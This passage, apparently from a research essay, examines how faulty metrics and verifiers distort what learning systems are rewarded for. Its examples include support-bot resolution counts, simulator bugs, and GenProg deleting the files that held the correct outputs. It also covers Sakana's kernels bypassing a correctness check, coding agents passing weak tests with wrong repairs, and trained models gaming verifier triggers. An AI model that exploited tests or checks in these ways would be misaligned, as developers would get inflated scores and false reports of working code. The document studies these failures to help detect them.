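The managers' rule doesn't measure the true outcome either. If 20 of the 45 customers who never write again after the evasive reply have given up, that reply solved at most 30 problems, but the rule counts 50. An agent trained on this rule could also learn to ask customers to wait ten days, because a complaint on the eleventh day would fall outside the attribution window.

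The numbers are invented, but companies do use rules like these. SparrowDesk, which sells support software, waits 24 hours before counting a resolution by its AI. If the customer writes again after that, the software treats the message as a new conversation and leaves the count unchanged. Intercom counts a resolution by its agent Fin if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. Zendesk waits 72 hours, then has a language model judge from the conversation whether the agent solved the problem. An earlier Zendesk definition required the AI evaluation to confirm that the bot's response was relevant, which is an easier test because a relevant answer can still fail to help.

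Some of Intercom's clients dispute the resolutions credited to Fin. One wrote in the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* that Fin had not solved 9 of the 16 tickets it was credited with over four weeks. Another client, bosbeest, wrote in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* that colleagues had noticed a wrong answer and stepped in before the customer could ask for a human. The software counted these conversations as resolved by Fin. In August 2026, someone started the thread *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a \*different\* channel*. They understood that Intercom withdraws a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, and asked what happens when the customer returns by another route.

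These individual complaints about bills are evidence that silence can be a poor sign of success, but none describes an agent that learned to be evasive because of the rule.

### Why Uber and Airbnb centralised their metrics

*The Journey Towards Metric Standardization* (Yu, Wu and Wang, 2021) describes how Uber found that two of its own tools disagreed on "Shopping Sessions", a metric that counts how often riders use the app. For the same city and period, one tool gave 6.53 million sessions and the other 6.20 million. The second tool used an outdated filter that left out some of the states a rider can pass through during a session.

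The gap is only 5%, but it may not be spread evenly. If the missing states belong to new screens, a learner rewarded for each recorded session would receive less reward for sending riders to those screens. Uber reports no such learner, so this example is hypothetical.

Two Uber teams defined "completed trips" separately because they used the metric for different purposes. Operations computed it from 18 months of stored data for daily dashboards, while Pricing Engineering computed it from another database that served live software. Because the data sat in different kinds of storage, nobody could easily check whether the two versions followed the same logic, so other teams wrote their own. In work with more than 30 teams and 10,000 metrics, Yu and colleagues often found duplicates with misleading names.

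Uber built a central platform, uMetric, on which each metric has exactly one definition. People use its metrics, and Uber also feeds them to machine learning models, including those for dynamic pricing. Yu and colleagues say that inconsistent metrics could lead to poor decisions, but they do not report that a model exploited an inconsistency.

Airbnb's trouble came from tables built on top of other tables. Xie and Mao (2022), in *Democratizing Metrics at Airbnb*, recall that in 2015 a correction in one table did not reach the tables derived from it, and different teams reported different numbers. Decision makers lost trust in the data. Airbnb first standardised its main tables. In dbt Labs' *Ep 1*, an interview about the project, product manager Robert Chang says this was necessary but not enough, because people ask for metrics, not tables. Two analysts can start from the same correct table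 of bookings and still disagree about whether to subtract cancellations.

Airbnb already had a shared collection of metrics, but only for A/B tests. In 2017 it began extending the idea to reporting and analysis with a system called Minerva, which grew to more than 12,000 metrics. The first version calculated results in advance, so anyone who needed a different breakdown had to wait for it. Xie and Mao write that some users instead rewrote the metric themselves, creating the kind of private copy Minerva was meant to replace.

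Airbnb's accounts, like Uber's, describe problems that inconsistent numbers caused for people. Neither company's accounts describe an optimizer that exploited the inconsistencies. A central definition also has a drawback for systems that learn, because a mistake in it reaches every model that trains on the metric, and there may be no second version left to check it against.

### Old and new records under one name

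A metric's definition can also change while the old records stay in the same table. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a feature whose code must handle data from before and after 1 November differently because the log format changed that day. If a training program doesn't include a rule for such a change, it treats two different metrics as one.

Suppose the support company switches from the 24-hour rule to the seven-day rule but keeps all its records under "resolved". If a share w of the records for each reply follows the old rule, the recorded rates are

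direct reply: 75 − 5w, and evasive reply: 50 + 40w.

The evasive reply scores higher when w is above 25/45, or about 56%. Even though the company has adopted the better rule, training continues to favour the evasive reply until enough old records have left the table.

Combining records from before and after a definition change can mislead training even if the change affects every action equally. Suppose a new rule lowers the recorded success of methods A and B by 10 points each. The company handled the same number of requests in each period, using A for 90% of them before the change and B for 90% afterwards.

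| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Success under the old rule | 70% | 72% |
| Success under the new rule | 60% | 62% |
| Success in the combined log | 69% | 63% |

B is better under either rule, but A leads by 6 points in the combined log because most of its records come from the lenient period. The weighting by probability described at the start removes this bias. Both periods then count equally for both methods, which gives 65% for A and 67% for B. The weighting doesn't help with the evasive reply, where the old rule itself favours one action.

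In both examples, the error depends on a date, and the policy can't create more records from the past. The advantage therefore fades as new data replaces old, provided the policy still tries the other action often enough to learn about it. A system that trains only on fresh data, as Cursor's does, would no longer be affected by the old definition after a few cycles.

The error lasts longer if old and new rules apply to different items at the same time. In a June 2017 update to *Metrics FYI* (2016), Facebook announced that it had repaired a logging fault in the counts for Like and Share buttons. Some high-traffic publishers would see higher numbers, but only for web addresses first shared after the repair. A recommender trained on these counts could raise its measured reward by choosing newer links from those publishers, even if readers liked the older ones just as much. Facebook did not report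 that any system did this.

### A threshold or denominator that moves

The remaining fault occurs when someone changes a metric's threshold or denominator, which changes the reward even though the policy and its users behave as before. If the reward changes by the same amount for every action, this at most adds noise, as in the Python example.

If Cursor counted a Tab suggestion as accepted only when it survived for a minute, suggestions might earn less reward while silence still earned 0, so Tab would make fewer suggestions.

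A new threshold can also change which of two actions earns more reward. Suppose 80% of people watch an autoplaying clip for at least three seconds and 5% for at least thirty, while 40% watch a lecture for three seconds and 30% for thirty. A recommender earns more reward by showing the clip if a view counts after three seconds, but by showing the lecture if it counts after thirty.

A metric's definition can also widen. Facebook's "link clicks" originally counted clicks to outside websites, but later included clicks to Facebook's own full-screen advertising pages and forms. Facebook updated the definition in its tools for creating advertisements before it updated its other tools. An optimizer rewarded for link clicks would now also gain from advertisements that keep people inside Facebook, even if the advertiser wanted visits to a shop. Intercom similarly changed its pricing from resolutions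 to "outcomes", which it counts whenever Fin completes an action that the customer configured. Neither company reports that a learner exploited the wider definition.

Redefining a ratio's denominator can change the metric even when viewers behave the same way. Mux's *Update to Exits Before Video Start in Monitoring Dashboard and API* (2023) describes a metric for viewers who give up before a video begins. Mux, which provides video software, used to divide the number of these viewers by everyone connected at the time, and now divides it by the viewers who are trying to start a video. If 10,000 people are connected, 500 of them are trying to start a video, and 50 give up, the change raises the metric from 0.5% to 10%.

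The choice of denominator would also affect what a policy learns. Under the old rule, a policy penalised for this metric could lower it by keeping people connected for longer, since the same 50 departures would give 0.4% with 12,500 people connected. To lower it under the new rule, the policy would have to help more viewers start their videos.

### Facebook's average viewing time

The best-known denominator error concerns a number that Facebook showed to advertisers and publishers. In September 2016, David Fischer, a vice president at Facebook, explained that the "average duration of video viewed" should have been the total time people spent watching a video, divided by the number of people who played it. Facebook had instead divided the total time by the number of views lasting at least three seconds. Therefore

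reported average = correct average / share of plays that lasted at least three seconds.

Fortune (2016) reported that the advertising agency Publicis told its clients Facebook had estimated the overstatement at 60% to 80%. By this formula, 56% to 63% of plays reached three seconds.

The share of viewers lost in the first three seconds probably differs a great deal between videos, and if so, the error favours some videos over others. If the share were the same for every video, the error would leave their order unchanged.

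| | Video X | Video Y |
|---|---|---|
| Plays | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Plays of at least three seconds | 800 | 300 |
| Total watching time | 8,000 seconds | 4,500 seconds |
| Correct average | 8 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Average by Facebook's calculation | 10 seconds | 15 seconds |

Y looks better because most people leave it immediately and aren't counted in the average. A system trained to raise this average could learn to choose openings that drive away all but the most interested viewers.

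Fischer's account does not indicate that any system was trained on the number. He wrote that the error did not affect bills or the results of media mix models, which advertisers use to divide their budgets between channels. However, *Facebook apologizes to advertisers for counting error* (Bailey, 2016) cites analysts who thought agencies might have used the number to plan campaigns.

According to Fortune (2018), advertisers who sued Facebook claimed that it had known of the error since January 2015 and that the overstatement was really 150% to 900%. If the denominator were the only cause of an overstatement that large, only 10% to 40% of plays would have reached three seconds. Facebook called the suit "without merit" but agreed to pay $40 million, as Fortune (2019) reported. The payment doesn't establish which estimate of the error was right. The *Final Judgment* (2020) covers more than a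 million advertisers who bought video advertisements between February 2015 and September 2016.

Two months after Fischer's post, Facebook disclosed further mistakes. One summary figure added up a page's daily reach over 7 or 28 days without removing repeat visitors. The correct numbers were 33% and 55% lower on average, while the graphs and exported data were correct. This error also depends on visitors' behaviour. If the same 100 people visit a page every day for a week, the faulty sum is 700 and the true reach is 100. If 100 new people visit each day, both are 700. A learner rewarded with the faulty sum would therefore get no more reward for attracting new readers than for bringing back the same ones. Facebook described only a dashboard error, so this is another measured bias with no known exploit.

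### Bad data from a Unity customer

Unity's case definitely involved a learning system. Unity sells software for making games and places advertisements in them, using its Audience Pinpointer tool to decide who should see which advertisement. In Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022), chief executive John Riccitiello told investors that a fault in Unity's platform had made Pinpointer less accurate. He also said that part of the company's training data had lost its value, partly because Unity had taken in bad data from a large customer.

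Unity estimated the cost at about $110 million for 2022. This figure covers both problems, as well as new features that Unity delayed while its engineers made repairs. The company did not say how much each contributed. It expected roughly 60% of the loss in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. The effects would outlast the faults because Unity had to rebuild the data, retrain its models, and then wait for customers to increase their spending again.

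Unity did not disclose what was wrong with the customer's data. The customer may have changed a definition, or events may have been missing or duplicated. The bad values may have been inputs to the models or the outcomes they learned from. The case still fits the description of an unstable data dependency, here on a signal owned by another company. Unity reported lower accuracy and lost revenue, but it did not report that its models had exploited the fault by adopting behaviour that the bad data rewarded.

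## What optimizers have done with bugs in simulators and test programs

Composer is the only learner in the production cases so far whose developers caught it exploiting a fault in the record. Many more such cases come from simulators and automated tests, where a program sets the task and calculates the score. Researchers can therefore rerun a strange result as often as they like and usually trace it to a few lines of code.

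Most of the older examples come from evolutionary search, which scores many variants of a design, keeps the best, and randomly changes them to make the next generation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories about such searches from the researchers involved. Some concern badly chosen goals. For instance, creatures selected for speed grew tall and fell over. In others, the goal was reasonable, but the program that measured it had a bug.

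### Bugs in simulated physics

In the 1990s, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks, selecting them for how well they swam. His simulator advanced time in small steps using Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant during each step. This worked well for ordinary movements, but errors could build up during fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

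A simple case shows why the bug was so selective. If a body part swings like a spring, each step of Euler's method multiplies its energy by

1 + (ωh)²,

where h is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a part that swings once per second gains 4% in energy over that second, which the drag of the water could easily absorb. A part that swings ten times per second ends the second with about 50 times its original energy. (Sims's actual step length may have been different.) The error was therefore systematic, and any creature that could twitch could trigger it.

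Sims found another bug when he bred creatures to jump. If a creature knocked two of its own corners together in a certain way, the collision code threw it into the air. Lehman and colleagues don't record how he noticed either bug, but both movements would have looked impossible on screen. After he repaired the simulator, the creatures evolved realistic ways of moving.

In later work by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, which made their simulation less accurate. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, sank into the ground between steps, and drifted along on the force with which the simulator pushed them back out. The researchers set a minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose the length of its steps.

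In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search to find ways to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected it to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Suspicious, he checked the search for bugs, found none, and turned to the simulator. There, very strong braking produced a force too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero. The scoring program treated zero force as a perfectly gentle landing, so some of the most violent braking earned the best score.

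### Full marks for missing files

GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, exploited a bug closer to the ones in logs. In one experiment, researchers scored each candidate program by how closely its output matched the correct output, stored in files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers inspected them by hand and found they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when it had nothing to compare. In a separate test, GenProg "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

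Lehman and colleagues classify both as badly chosen goals. But the way the scoring code handles a missing file is also a bug, much like giving a lost event a default reward in a logging pipeline.

After one candidate deleted the files, every candidate scored perfectly, so the scores could no longer be used to choose between them.

### A million points in Q\*bert

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a related method to train neural networks to play Atari games. Each round, their program made 798 variants of a network by adding random noise to its 1.7 million parameters. Each variant played a game, and the program averaged the 50 highest-scoring variants to make the next network, giving more weight to the best.

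In Q\*bert, the player jumps between platforms to complete a level. One trained network completed the first level and then jumped around apparently at random. The platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million, but the game did not advance to the second level. The best published score had been about 24,000. The researchers saw this while watching the network play but could not explain it. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

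Only one of three training runs found the exploit, which then failed in 22 of 30 test games. Even so, that run's network averaged about 263,000 points, while the next best run averaged about 16,700. The bug yielded nearly a million points each time it worked, so it would beat ordinary play if it worked in one game out of 60. Logged outcomes rarely carry such large rewards. If a completed task counts as 1, a fault that creates a false success in one session out of 60 raises the average by less than 2 percentage points.

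In a second strategy, the network repeatedly jumped off the platform to lure an enemy to its death. It is hard to tell whether this exploited a bug or a feature. Lehman and colleagues write that the game failed to count the lost life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the network did lose a life but earned enough points for a new one, in which case the game may have been working as designed.

None of these searches had a model of its scorer. The Q\*bert program received a total score for each game but no information about how the game calculated it, and the network processed only the last few screen images. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution lacks "foresight and intentionality". The observed exploits therefore involved no intent, even the one in which a candidate destroyed the files that would have exposed it.

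These examples give little evidence of how often optimizers exploit bugs. Lehman and colleagues' collection is a selection of "greatest hits" from 90 stories that researchers sent in, and they believe that most such cases go unpublished because researchers fix the bug and carry on.

### Sakana's graphics programs

In newer systems, language models propose the changes that older searches made at random. In February 2025 Sakana AI presented a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system's kernels were at least as fast as the standard versions on 186 of 250 tasks. It reported a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks, and speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations.

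For each task, language models propose several kernels, and a test program times them and compares their output with the standard version's. The models then receive up to five kernels that passed, in order from slowest to fastest, as examples for the next round.

Outsiders could not confirm the speed-ups. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels. Within days, Sakana said in a statement that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

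The tasks came from a benchmark called KernelBench, whose developers have described a similar fault. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* explains that a kernel that calculates nothing can pass if the evaluation code reads the kernel's answer from reused memory, which may still hold the correct answer from an earlier calculation. As with GenProg's deleted files, the scoring code does not check that the candidate produced anything, and a kernel that does no work is also very fast.

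Sakana's statement does not establish whether the language models recognised the fault, but the search would have favoured the false kernel either way. Once such a kernel passed, it would rank among the fastest, and the search could give it back to the models as an example to improve on.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the company, reports an average speed-up of 3.13× over 200 tasks, but only 1.49× without the tasks that had loopholes. It cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found problems in about 40 KernelBench tasks. In some, the correct outputs are so small that rounding errors can be larger than them, which makes it hard for a test to distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones.

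Some kernels had false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. One false speed-up of 100 times adds about 0.5 to an average over 200 tasks, so three or four could account for the whole difference, though they would hardly change a median.

Sakana had also released an archive of its kernels and suggested training new models on them. A year later, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own kernels with those in the archive. For each problem, the researchers took the fastest archived kernel marked correct. If their review found that it gamed the test or contained no real CUDA code, they rejected it and moved on to the next fastest. Anyone who trained a model on the archive without such a review could have passed the scoring errors on to that model.

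### Tests that accept wrong repairs

Automated tests also supply the reward for many coding agents. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often such tests accept a wrong repair. He gave a language model the description of a bug, the relevant tests and part of the developers' fix, and asked for repairs that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. He then ran each passing repair alongside the developers' fix and counted it as wrong only if the two behaved differently.

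With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (22.4%) accepted such a repair, as did between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection built for training. The first version of the audit reported 28.6% for SWE-bench, and Gupta and Joshi still cite nearly the same number. That figure was too high because three of the 14 tasks counted had accepted only the developers' own fix, which the attacker had copied or rewritten slightly.

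With the same tests, the rate rose to 57.8% when Rajan used the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some of these repairs may be valid alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug description mentions gives rates of 8.2% for the older model and 21.8% for the newer one.

These attackers had instructions to cheat and had seen part of the answer, unlike a model in training. The 5,016 attempts that developers used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B are more relevant evidence. The developers kept attempts whose repairs passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward. Rajan ran 873 of these repairs alongside the correct fixes, and 169 gave a different answer on a case from the bug description. A language model judged 60 of those 169 wrong, or 6.9% of the 873. With other reviewers the figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%, but no person checked the verdicts. The same method gave 5.4%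 for R2E-Gym's training data, and a similar one gave 2.3% for a dataset Nvidia released.

Some of the wrong repairs worked only for the exact case in the test. One left out security checks that the tests did not cover. For two of the nine in Nvidia's data, the tests covered only unrelated work that the developers had submitted together with the fix, so a repair that ignored the bug received full reward. This mismatch resembles a faulty join. *TestJack* (2026) describes a similar one in a library website. The task concerned readers' notes on books, but the two tests, which were meant to check that conflicting entries survived, used bookshelves instead. The paper calls the passing repair reward hacking but makes no claim about the model's intent.

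Rajan's own software also had two faults. One program looked up incorrect repairs by their position in a results file, but a later run had replaced the file, so 19 of 20 lookups returned something other than the repair he had verified. Another program dropped any part of a repair that did not fit the code and tested the rest. Neither fault raised an error, and he discovered them only when he ran the repairs again.

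Other audits found many defects that would affect training differently. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of 731 tasks. In one category, the grading software determined the score regardless of the solution. If training compares several attempts at the same task, such a defect gives every attempt the same reward and therefore an advantage of zero. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks in the SWE-Gym collection and found 1,091 whose tests rejected a valid alternative repair, though its two auditing systems disagreed on 128 of those. Such tests push a model towards the developers' way of fixing a bug and away from other valid repairs.

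Estimates of how often models benefit from weak tests vary widely. On the benchmark DeepSWE, Rajan confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing repairs (0.9%) were wrong, and calls this a lower bound. TestJack rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark, but it examined different attempts and used a different rule for confirming errors. Rajan also used Sonnet 5.5 to exploit some SWE-bench tasks, and found that models' pass rate on those tasks was 28.6 points higher than on others of similar difficulty. Most of that gap arose because those tasks were easier to pass in general, so a high pass rate is poor evidence of an exploit.

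An audit counts the wrong repairs that training could reinforce, but it doesn't show whether training reinforces them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found no increase in wrong repairs in small models.

### How far the comparison with production logs holds

A simulator gives an optimizer far more chances than live training does to change its behaviour and try again. The Q\*bert program ran for ten hours on 400 processors. At 798 games per round, a thousand rounds come to about 800,000 games. Composer's live training completes two cycles in ten hours. Each cycle includes a huge number of user interactions, but the policy can build on what it has learned only after an update.

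A production fault has to last long enough for training to respond to it. In the example with methods A and B, a five-point error took 220 updates to raise B from 10% to 90% of requests, or 46 days at five hours per update. If a new software release had repaired the fault after two weeks, B would have reached only 30%. These times depend on the example's step size, which was arbitrary. The Q\*bert bug, by contrast, had been in the game for decades and was the same in every attempt.

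Simulated creatures can also try absurd movements without doing any harm. A company deploys a system that already works and stops it if it behaves wildly, so an exploit as remote from normal behaviour as the one in Q\*bert is unlikely in production. Faults that depend on common behaviour are easier to find. Both of Composer's exploits were of this kind, since coding agents often make malformed calls and ask questions anyway. However, developers also train coding agents in simulated environments, and an agent can carry a habit it acquires there into the product.

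Other differences make production pipelines more vulnerable. Sims had to trust one simulator, whereas the record of a kept edit passes through a client, an upload queue, deduplication, a join, a metric and a filter, often run by different teams. Suppose a pipeline has eight steps, and each has a 2% chance of developing a silent fault each month, independently of the others. The chance of at least one new fault is 15% in a month and 86% in a year. Most faults would be too small or too evenly spread to change what the policy learns, but the policy is exposed to a new set every few releases.

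Simulator bugs differ from logging errors most in how people notice them. Feldt became suspicious because the brakes were nearly perfect. The Q\*bert score was 40 times the record, and Sims could see creatures flying through the air. People checking a log have no perfect score or law of physics to compare it with. When B took over, measured success rose from 60.2% to 61.8%, which looks like ordinary improvement.

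Simulators also let researchers test whether a suspicious result comes from a bug. Babak Hodjat once evolved a solution that seemed too small to be correct, and he expected to find a bug in the scoring. He tested it on every possible input, and it was right every time. Nobody can rerun last month's user sessions to check a result this way, because each session happened once and the log may be the only record of it.

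The old stories show that selection alone can find errors that the programmers missed, and that holds for any system that reinforces whatever scores well. But researchers told these stories because the results were ridiculous. A bug that made Sims's creatures 2% faster would probably have gone unnoticed, and most logging faults would produce small, plausible gains of that kind.

A pipeline's good record under one optimizer is also limited evidence of how it will do under the next. Rajan's rate rose from 22.4% to 57.8% because he changed the attacker while keeping the tests the same. His attackers were looking for weaknesses and a recommender is not, so the size of that increase can't be used to predict what will happen with logs. But if a team switches to a model that can produce a wider range of behaviour, a previously harmless fault in its pipeline may become exploitable even though nobody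 has changed the logging code.

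## Experiments that train models on faulty rewards

Researchers who study verifiers can put an error into the reward on purpose and measure how it affects training, rather than rely on somebody noticing a simulator bug. They choose a task for which a program can compute the right answer, such as arithmetic, and add a rule that marks some answers wrongly. They train the model on the faulty marks and also record the correct ones. They therefore know the true outcome of every attempt, which a company with a faulty log does not, and they can vary the error while keeping everything else the same. These experiments contain no event log, but they are the closest controlled test of how a logging fault affects a trained model.

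### One arithmetic task with many kinds of error

Egashira and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals. A typical question is 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with the answer 79.637. Training lasted up to 500 steps, and at each step the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions. The researchers chose the difficulty so that both models began at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with a correct verifier.

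They then repeated the training with different faults in the verifier. Some were random, such as accepting half of all wrong answers. Others depended on what the model wrote, such as accepting any answer that contained a certain word. The table shows what share of 500 new questions the trained models solved.

| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
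| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

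Random errors mostly delayed learning. The clearest exception was OLMo trained with half of its correct answers rejected, which ended 13.5 points below the model trained with the correct verifier. It might have caught up with more training.

Systematic false negatives did little damage because the models learned to avoid whatever the verifier rejected. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that kept the language detector from identifying its answers as English. Both models then learned the arithmetic, so Egashira and colleagues count the effect as a delay in learning. But their true reward checks only the number, and a user who asked in English would probably consider an answer in Chinese a failure.

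False positives were worse. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from, and its accuracy plateaued well below its normal level. The word "Certainly" also caused a plateau, and "python" caused the collapse mentioned earlier, in which the models invented the output of Python-like code.

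These two results differ widely when the model gets 16 tries at each question. The untrained Qwen model solves 86.2% of the questions at least once. After training with "Certainly", it solves 90.0%, almost as many as with the correct verifier (91.0%), so it can still do the sums but does them less reliably. After training with "python", it solves 4.0%, so training suppressed an ability that the model had at the start.

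The same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapse appeared with three random seeds and in a version of OLMo with 32 billion parameters. Two other training algorithms gave broadly similar results.

### Whether the trigger comes with good or bad answers

Both words earned the same false reward, so the size of the error can't explain why one was so much more harmful. Egashira and colleagues explain it with conditional advantage, which measures whether answers containing a trigger tend to be truly better or worse than the others. For a trigger t,

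C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A\*(y),

where S_t is the set of answers that contain t, the sum runs over those answers, and A\*(y) is the advantage that answer y would have with a correct verifier.

Suppose a model writes four answers and two are correct. A correct verifier gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the trigger appears in both correct answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or +0.33. If the trigger appears in one correct answer and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −0.33.

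To test the idea, the researchers collected three-word phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. For each of about 60 phrases, they trained a separate copy of OLMo with a verifier that accepted every answer containing the phrase.

| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
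| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage becomes more common along with correct work, so accuracy rises and then stalls. For instance, the model trained on "to the result" wrote that phrase at every addition and still got many sums right.

The two phrases with a negative conditional advantage had opposite effects, although their advantages were almost equal. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt's instructions, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" disappeared from the answers, and the model learned arithmetic about as well as with a correct verifier.

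The likely reason is that the trigger phrase competes with correct arithmetic. At the start, an answer with the trigger phrase always earns a reward of 1, while other answers earn it only about 20% of the time, but this advantage shrinks as the arithmetic improves. If each answer contains the phrase independently, "reason step by" appears at least once in 42% of four-answer groups, compared with 22% for "let me verify". Training therefore has more chances to reinforce the more common phrase while its advantage is still large.

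A trigger is also less dangerous when it produces the false reward only some of the time. When "python" triggered the reward in 80% of cases, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. The Qwen model began to collapse, then recovered after about step 100. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word and learned almost normally.

Comparing measured rewards explains the result at 50% better than the low conditional advantage that Gupta and Joshi propose. Conditional advantage depends only on the true rewards, so it doesn't change with how often the trigger is rewarded. With a correct verifier, Qwen reaches about 86%. An invented answer earns 0.5 on average in the 50% case and 0.8 in the other, so careful arithmetic eventually earns more than either, though only slightly more than 0.8. As with methods A and B, the worse method wins only if the error is larger than the better method's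 true lead.

The same faulty verifier can harm one model and not another. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python", so the fault never took effect. But when the verifier accepted near misses, the model collapsed at every tolerance they tried except the tightest, 0.01%. They suspect that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so the reward did little to improve it.

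Faults can also interact. When a verifier rejected answers in English and accepted answers containing "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese and so stopped producing the trigger word. Its training was only delayed, whereas OLMo collapsed completely under the same two faults.

### A narrower error that did more harm

The verifier that accepted near misses did so both above and below the right answer. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, keeping only the part above the right answer or only the part below. This produced fewer false positives at the start, because the new rule accepted only answers that the old one would also have accepted. Yet both models ended up worse than with the full range, especially OLMo.

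Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided range pushes the model towards answers that are too high or too low. For the question with the answer 79.637 and a tolerance of 10%, the symmetric rule accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. A model that makes small errors in both directions earns the most reward when its answers centre on the middle of that range, which is the right answer. The one-sided rule accepts only 79.6 to 87.6, whose middle is about 83.6. A model whose answers centre on the right value now loses its reward whenever it errs downwards, so it earns reward more reliably by answering about 5% too high. This example is an interpretation of the result, and the paper did not test it directly.

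Engineers who measured only the false-positive rate before training would have chosen the narrower rule. The word "Python" would also have misled them, because it rarely appears before training and so produces few false positives until training makes it common.

The damage also depends on how easily a model can produce the trigger. When the verifier accepted any answer within a certain length range, the models mostly failed to write answers of that length, and the false-positive rate stayed below 30% in most runs. The damage was greatest for lengths around 300 tokens, which the answers reached even with a correct verifier.

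### Errors that came with the tests

All of these errors were artificial. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a July 2026 preprint by Zhang, studied errors that already existed in the tests for MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 extra tests per exercise.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 exercises for 400 steps. One version rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the other rewarded programs that passed the extra tests. Everything else was the same, and each version ran with five random seeds. Unlike a random error, an incomplete test accepts the same wrong program every time.

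The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both sets of models on 292 new tasks. The models trained on the original tests did only 0.20 points worse, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set before the experiment. The false positives inflated the measured reward considerably without a comparable loss of ability.

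The share of rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Not all of these programs were wrong, because some of the extra tests rejected acceptable code. As Zhang's audit ruled out more of these cases, the estimated share with real bugs fell from 69% to 48%, so even the more thorough tests needed checking.

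The mistakes that passed the tests seem to be ones the models already made before training, not new ones that training taught them. Zhang had three untrained models, including a DeepSeek and a Llama model, write new programs for exercises where particular mistakes kept passing the tests. For 9 of 11 of these mistakes, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among those from training. Sixteen sample programs per exercise, written before training, also predicted fairly well which exercises would later reward wrong code (a rank correlation of 0.80).

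Training had opportunities to reinforce wrong code. In 12% to 14% of the groups in which at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive. In the other groups with false positives, correct programs earned the same reward, so wrong programs had no advantage.

This case may also differ from "python" because a trick that works on one exercise rarely works on others. The word "python" earned a reward on every arithmetic question, so each success strengthened the same habit. A bug that the tests for one exercise miss is usually useless in the next. In the exercise with the most persistent error, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different, which gives no sign that the model had settled on one trick.

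The experiment was limited to small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. It also left little room for a faulty reward to do worse, because training improved the models by less than 3 points on new MBPP exercises even with the extra tests as the reward. Zhang later ran two of the models for 800 steps and again found no growth, but for the Llama model the test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

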